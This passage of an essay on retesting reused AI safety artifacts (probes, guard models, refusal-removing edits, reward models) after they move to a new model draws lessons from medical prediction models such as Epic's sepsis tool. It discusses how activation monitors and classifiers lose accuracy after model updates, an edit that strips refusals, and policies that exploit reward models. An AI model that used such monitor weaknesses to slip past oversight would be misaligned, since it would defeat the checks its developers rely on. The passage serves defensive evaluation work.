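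| Alpman and Altun | A sycophancy probe moved to another model | AUC 0.82 | AUC 0.62 | Record the new model's answers to the test prompts |
| Glass and colleagues | Fine-tuning followed a brevity edit to SOLAR | Answers fell from 127 to 72 tokens | 128 tokens | Ask the same questions again |
| Pham and colleagues | A small guard model read agent logs instead of chats | Calibration error of 2–9 points | 49 points | Label a small sample of logs |
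| Priye and colleagues | Off-topic questions rose from 6% to 30% | Certified as at least 90% right | 75% right | Count question types in a sample of recent traffic |

People do reuse artifacts this way, as the Amazon team did with a downloaded reward model, but we can't estimate from these cases how common such reuse is or how often it fails. Researchers chose which artifacts and changes to study, often because they suspected a problem.

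### Artifacts that only read

Testing a probe or guard model that only reads activations or text requires examples from the new model. If the labels describe the prompts, as with harmful requests, they stay correct, and the developer only has to run the old prompts through the new model. To test a guard that checks responses, the developer needs responses from the new model and new labels for them.

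OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to get such responses before release. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates of forbidden content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. OpenAI used the replies to forecast the new model's behaviour, but a developer could also run a guard model on them. Everything before the final reply still comes from the old model and its users.

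To test a reused probe, the developer then trains a second probe directly on the new model, using part of the new examples, and compares both probes on the rest. If both do badly, a better map between the models won't help much.

Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text shows whether the probe adds anything. Both need to be tested on the new kind of text, because the text classifier's score can change even more than the probe's. In Alpman and Altun's tests on malicious instructions, a word-frequency classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on examples that resembled its training data but 0.59 on a differently worded set, where transferred logistic probes had 0.85. The test set must also be free of superficial cues that reveal the label, such as prompt length or a fixed template. Alpman and Altun discarded early versions of their data that had these cues, and they matched the two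 classes for length in several of the final sets.

The last step is to reset the threshold using harmless text from the new context, check the false-alarm rate on a separate set of harmless text from that context, and measure how many unsafe examples the filter still catches.

### Edits and steering vectors

An artifact that changes a model's behaviour needs a behavioural test, repeated after each further round of training, because a single round can undo much of the change. Glass and colleagues tested an edit against refusals by asking five chat models 100 harmful questions each and having a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The rate rose to 61% after supervised fine-tuning, whereas it was 7% after reinforcement learning. As with the brevity edit, the reversal was barely visible in the weights.

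Testing an edited model after each training stage, rather than only at the end, makes it easier to tell which stage undid the edit. This takes little extra work because the prompts and the judge are already in place. Training an unedited copy in the same way also helps. If that copy changes too, the training itself explains part of the result.

The number of prompts matters more here than small differences between training runs. When Glass and colleagues ran one condition five times, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points. But with 100 prompts, a measured rate of 61% for one model has a margin of error of about 10 points, because other prompts would have given a somewhat different rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 6% to 16% at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 150 prompts for each version of the model.

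### Rewards that train another agent

A reward used for training needs the most expensive test, which is to freeze it and train a new agent from scratch. McKinney and colleagues note that earlier papers usually gave such tests only a short section. Their own design, with ten runs of reward learning and five new agents for each, separates two sources of variation. Let σ_R be the standard deviation in performance between rewards, and σ_A the standard deviation between agents trained on the same reward. With R rewards and A agents for each, the standard error of the overall average is

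√(σ_R² / R + σ_A² / (R × A)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points between rewards (σ_R) and 10 points between agents trained on the same reward (σ_A). Ten rewards with five agents each give a standard error of 6.5 points. Training fifty agents on a single reward would take about as much agent training, but the standard error would be 20 points, because one reward gives no information about how much another would differ. Someone judging a reward-learning method therefore needs several rewards, but a developer who wants to reuse one particular reward needs only enough agents to see how reliably that reward works.

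The new agents should train for at least as long as the planned use, since the repaired insulin reward failed only in longer runs. More than one training setting is also worth trying. When Malik and colleagues found that some highly ranked reward models barely improved their policy, they repeated the training with a weaker penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The gap remained, so an unlucky choice of penalty is a less likely explanation.

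The reward model's score rises both when the policy improves and when the policy exploits the reward model, so developers need a separate measure of success. Researchers can use the true reward in simulations, but for language models they need tasks with checkable answers, human ratings, or a judge that had no part in the training. Reporting only each policy's best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, can hide a later decline, so a developer should look at the whole run.

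Before doing any of this, a developer can score a few hundred samples from the new policy with each reward model and discard the models that give the samples nearly identical scores or often rank them wrongly.

### How many examples and model families

Recall is a proportion, so the usual formula for proportions gives the number of unsafe examples needed:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected recall, d the margin of error, and 1.96 the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. Estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes

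1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

unsafe examples. Safe examples don't count towards this number. If recall turns out to be only 50%, the same 138 examples give a margin of about 8 points, and a margin of 5 points would take 384.

Finding 138 unsafe examples can be the hardest part. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample would need about 1.6 million replies to yield 138 violations. Developers therefore write unsafe examples themselves or search for them. Searching with the old classifier makes its recall look too high, because the search finds examples the classifier already catches and leaves out those it misses.

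For false alarms, a sample with no errors still leaves room for a low error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n harmless examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a probe or classifier raises no false alarms on 300 harmless examples, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is just under 1%. A single alarm among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the traffic, since a service with a million harmless messages a day could still get 10,000 false alarms daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless examples without an alarm.

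Alpman and Altun tested their moved probes on 100 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, and the probes flagged none of them. Two text classifiers flagged 22% and 43% of the same prompts. The difference is too large to be chance, but with only 100 prompts, the probes' result only rules out a false-alarm rate above about 3%. The prompts were synthetic and checked by the researchers, not real user messages, so even that limit applies only to similar prompts.

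The same formula shows how little a few model families can establish. Suppose a probe works on four families, drawn independently from all the families it might be used on. With n = 4,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

Even with four successes out of four, the probe could fail on up to 53% of model families. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 successes without a failure. The calculation also assumes that families are drawn at random, but researchers usually pick well-known models with public weights. The result therefore doesn't cover a company's private model if that model differs from them in a relevant way. The formula applies to training runs too. If five new agents all succeed on a frozen reward, the failure rate could still be up to 45%.

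### Thirty pairs from six models

Alpman and Altun's 30 ordered pairs of an old and a new model come from only six models, so the 30 results aren't independent. Each model appears in ten pairs, five times as the old model and five times as the new one. If one model represents harmfulness in an unusual way, it can affect all ten results.

A simple model of the scores shows how much this matters. Let the score for moving a probe from model i to model j be

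score = m + sᵢ + tⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where m is the overall average, sᵢ depends on the old model, tⱼ on the new one, and eᵢⱼ on the particular pair. If these effects are independent, the variance of the average over all 30 pairs is

σ_s² / 6 + σ_t² / 6 + σ_e² / 30.

If all three variances are 1, the result is 0.37. For 30 pairs with no models in common, it would be 3/30 = 0.10. The 30 real pairs therefore carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Even eight may be too high, because two of the six models are from the Qwen family and two are from the Gemma family.

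Alpman and Altun allow for this by resampling the old and new models separately, 2,000 times, and by repeating the analysis with one model or one family left out. Across their four main tasks, the average AUC was 0.054 higher for mean-shift probes than for logistic probes, and the uncertainty interval for the difference stayed above zero. On TruthfulQA alone, the interval included zero. They acknowledge that six models are few for this kind of resampling.

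### Testing an old artifact or building a new one

For a linear probe, running the full set of tests takes more work than rebuilding, because one test compares the reused probe with one trained on the new model. Once the new probe exists, there is little reason to keep the reused one unless it performs better.

Reusing a probe makes more sense when nobody has labelled examples for the new model yet. But without labels, nobody can test the probe on that model, and the only evidence that it works comes from a few other models. A developer in this position could use the probe to choose conversations for review, then label both the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find out what the probe misses. The developer can later use those labels to test the old probe or train a new one.

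Guard models and reward models take far more data and computing to build, so testing an existing one is usually cheaper. Let c be the cost of a test, q the chance that the artifact fails in the new context, s the chance that the test reveals the failure, and L the loss that the developer would then avoid. The test is worth running if

c < q × s × L.

Suppose a trial run costs 5% as much as a full training run and would detect 80% of failures, saving the cost of the full run each time. The trial is worth running if the reward model has more than about a 6% chance of failing. If a failure could also harm users, the potential loss is larger and the trial is worth running at a much lower chance of failure.

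A rebuilt artifact still needs testing because it can have faults of its own, like the native readers that learned to leave out a model's secret word. But a developer who rebuilds doesn't have to explain why the old artifact failed, which is often harder than replacing it.

### Internal and external validation in medicine

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because hospitals often use prediction models built elsewhere. Researchers there distinguish internal validation, which uses the data the model came from, from external validation, which uses other data. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) count testing on a held-out part of the original dataset as internal validation, which is meant to correct for overfitting. In one of their examples, a model that predicted muscle injuries in footballers scored 0.64 on its training data and 0.59 after the correction,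 on a scale that works like AUC. The usual held-out test of a probe is also internal validation.

A well-known warning is the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used the model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and about one alert in eight was right, but it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

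The change of hospital may not be the main reason for the lower accuracy of Epic's sepsis model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician acted. So the test changed both the patients and the meaning of the label, and a single score can't separate the two effects. Alpman and Altun could separate them for sycophancy because they also scored the old probe on the old model against the new model's labels.

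Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the original model's in every system. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution run its own validation.

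The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each score counted separately. At the level of single scores, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Similarly, if a guard model checks every message and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of harmless 50-message conversations, assuming its errors are independent. A developer who tests the guard on single messages but uses it to block whole conversations would see far more false alarms than expected.

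### If the artifact stays with one model

A developer may object that if a probe will only ever monitor one model, its failure on another does no harm. Sperrin and colleagues take the same view of hospitals. They discuss T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester to detect heart attacks in patients with chest pain. If a single Manchester hospital wants to use T-MACS, it needs to know how well the model works on its own patients, and a test in Australia would add little. When the development data is large and represents the intended patients, a careful internal validation can be enough.

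The objection is right, but it excuses the developer from testing only while the pairing stays the same. If a hospital in London adopts T-MACS, Sperrin and colleagues want a new validation there, even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, a probe moved to the next version of a language model becomes part of a new pairing. Even without such a move, patients or users can change between the test and the use.

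The objection also doesn't help someone who publishes an artifact for others to use. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward is only good enough for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function. Publishing such a reward invites others to rely on something nobody has tested.

When a test in the exact setting isn't possible, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing the "validation gap", the difference between the tested population and the intended one. One way to measure it is to train a classifier to tell the two populations apart. If they overlap, reweighting the tested patients can correct for part of the difference. For a guard model, comparing the populations could reveal that users now write longer messages. But if a probe is used on an updated model with the same prompts as before, comparing the prompts would reveal nothing,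 because the change is in the activations.

An external test doesn't permanently establish that a model is valid either. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a single external validation as a snapshot of one place, one period and one group of patients. Sperrin and colleagues want researchers to say that a model is valid for a particular population, not just that it is valid.

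### What a report of a transfer test should contain

Medical researchers also have a standard for reporting these studies, called TRIPOD. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) extends it to models built with machine learning, following two survey rounds with up to 200 participants and a consensus meeting. Its checklist of 27 main items covers what researchers should report, not how they should build or test a model. A study can therefore follow it and still lack an external validation, but readers will be able to see that the validation is missing.

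Several items have a natural counterpart for a reused probe.

| What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report | Counterpart for a reused probe |
|---|---|
| Differences between the development and evaluation data | Which model, layer, token position and prompt format changed |
| Why the sample was large enough, separately for development and evaluation | Numbers of unsafe and harmless examples from the new model |
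| Differences in performance between hospitals or countries | Separate results for each model and family |
| Any updating, such as recalibration, and the performance afterwards | Results before and after a threshold reset |

The last row matters because an adapted artifact is no longer the one originally tested. For example, Wong and colleagues can't tell how well Epic's second version works without fine-tuning, because all four health systems had fine-tuned it.

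### What developers say about retesting

The system cards that AI companies publish with new models describe a lot of safety testing, but not all of it tests the classifiers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of two of the three models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities and used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes it and tests again.

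The same card's scores for forbidden content and jailbreaks come from testing the models without their safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure the model's own behaviour, but the scores can't serve as a transfer test for the classifiers because they would be the same if every classifier had stopped working.

In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna with "the same set of safeguards" as in July. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim studied this situation for activation classifiers, where the ranking of prompts usually holds after an update but the old threshold may no longer work. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify whether it refitted its classifiers or checked their thresholds on the updated models. OpenAI could answer this by reporting each classifier's recall and false-alarm rate on the same labelled prompts before and after the update.

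Safeguards can also change between releases. In a post on preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its protections against cyberattacks with every launch since February and describes how it tested them. So a score from an earlier launch applies to neither the current model nor the current safeguards.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that the new model may help find software vulnerabilities. Some requests that used to count as unsafe are now allowed, so their old labels are wrong. Rerunning the old test set without correcting those labels would count the intended change as a failure.

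Outside testers usually examine the whole system. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* assessed its biology safeguards with harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. Such a test covers the model and classifier together, as people use them, which is what Sperrin and colleagues ask for. But a refusal can come from either one, so a good result doesn't show that the classifier still works. If the next model refuses less often by itself, a classifier weakness that made no difference before could start to matter.

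These statements all concern safeguards around a finished model, not the reward models used to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does caution more generally that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. When a classifier has no misses on a test set, the number of unsafe examples in that set determines how high its miss rate could still be. A system card could report that number next to the score.
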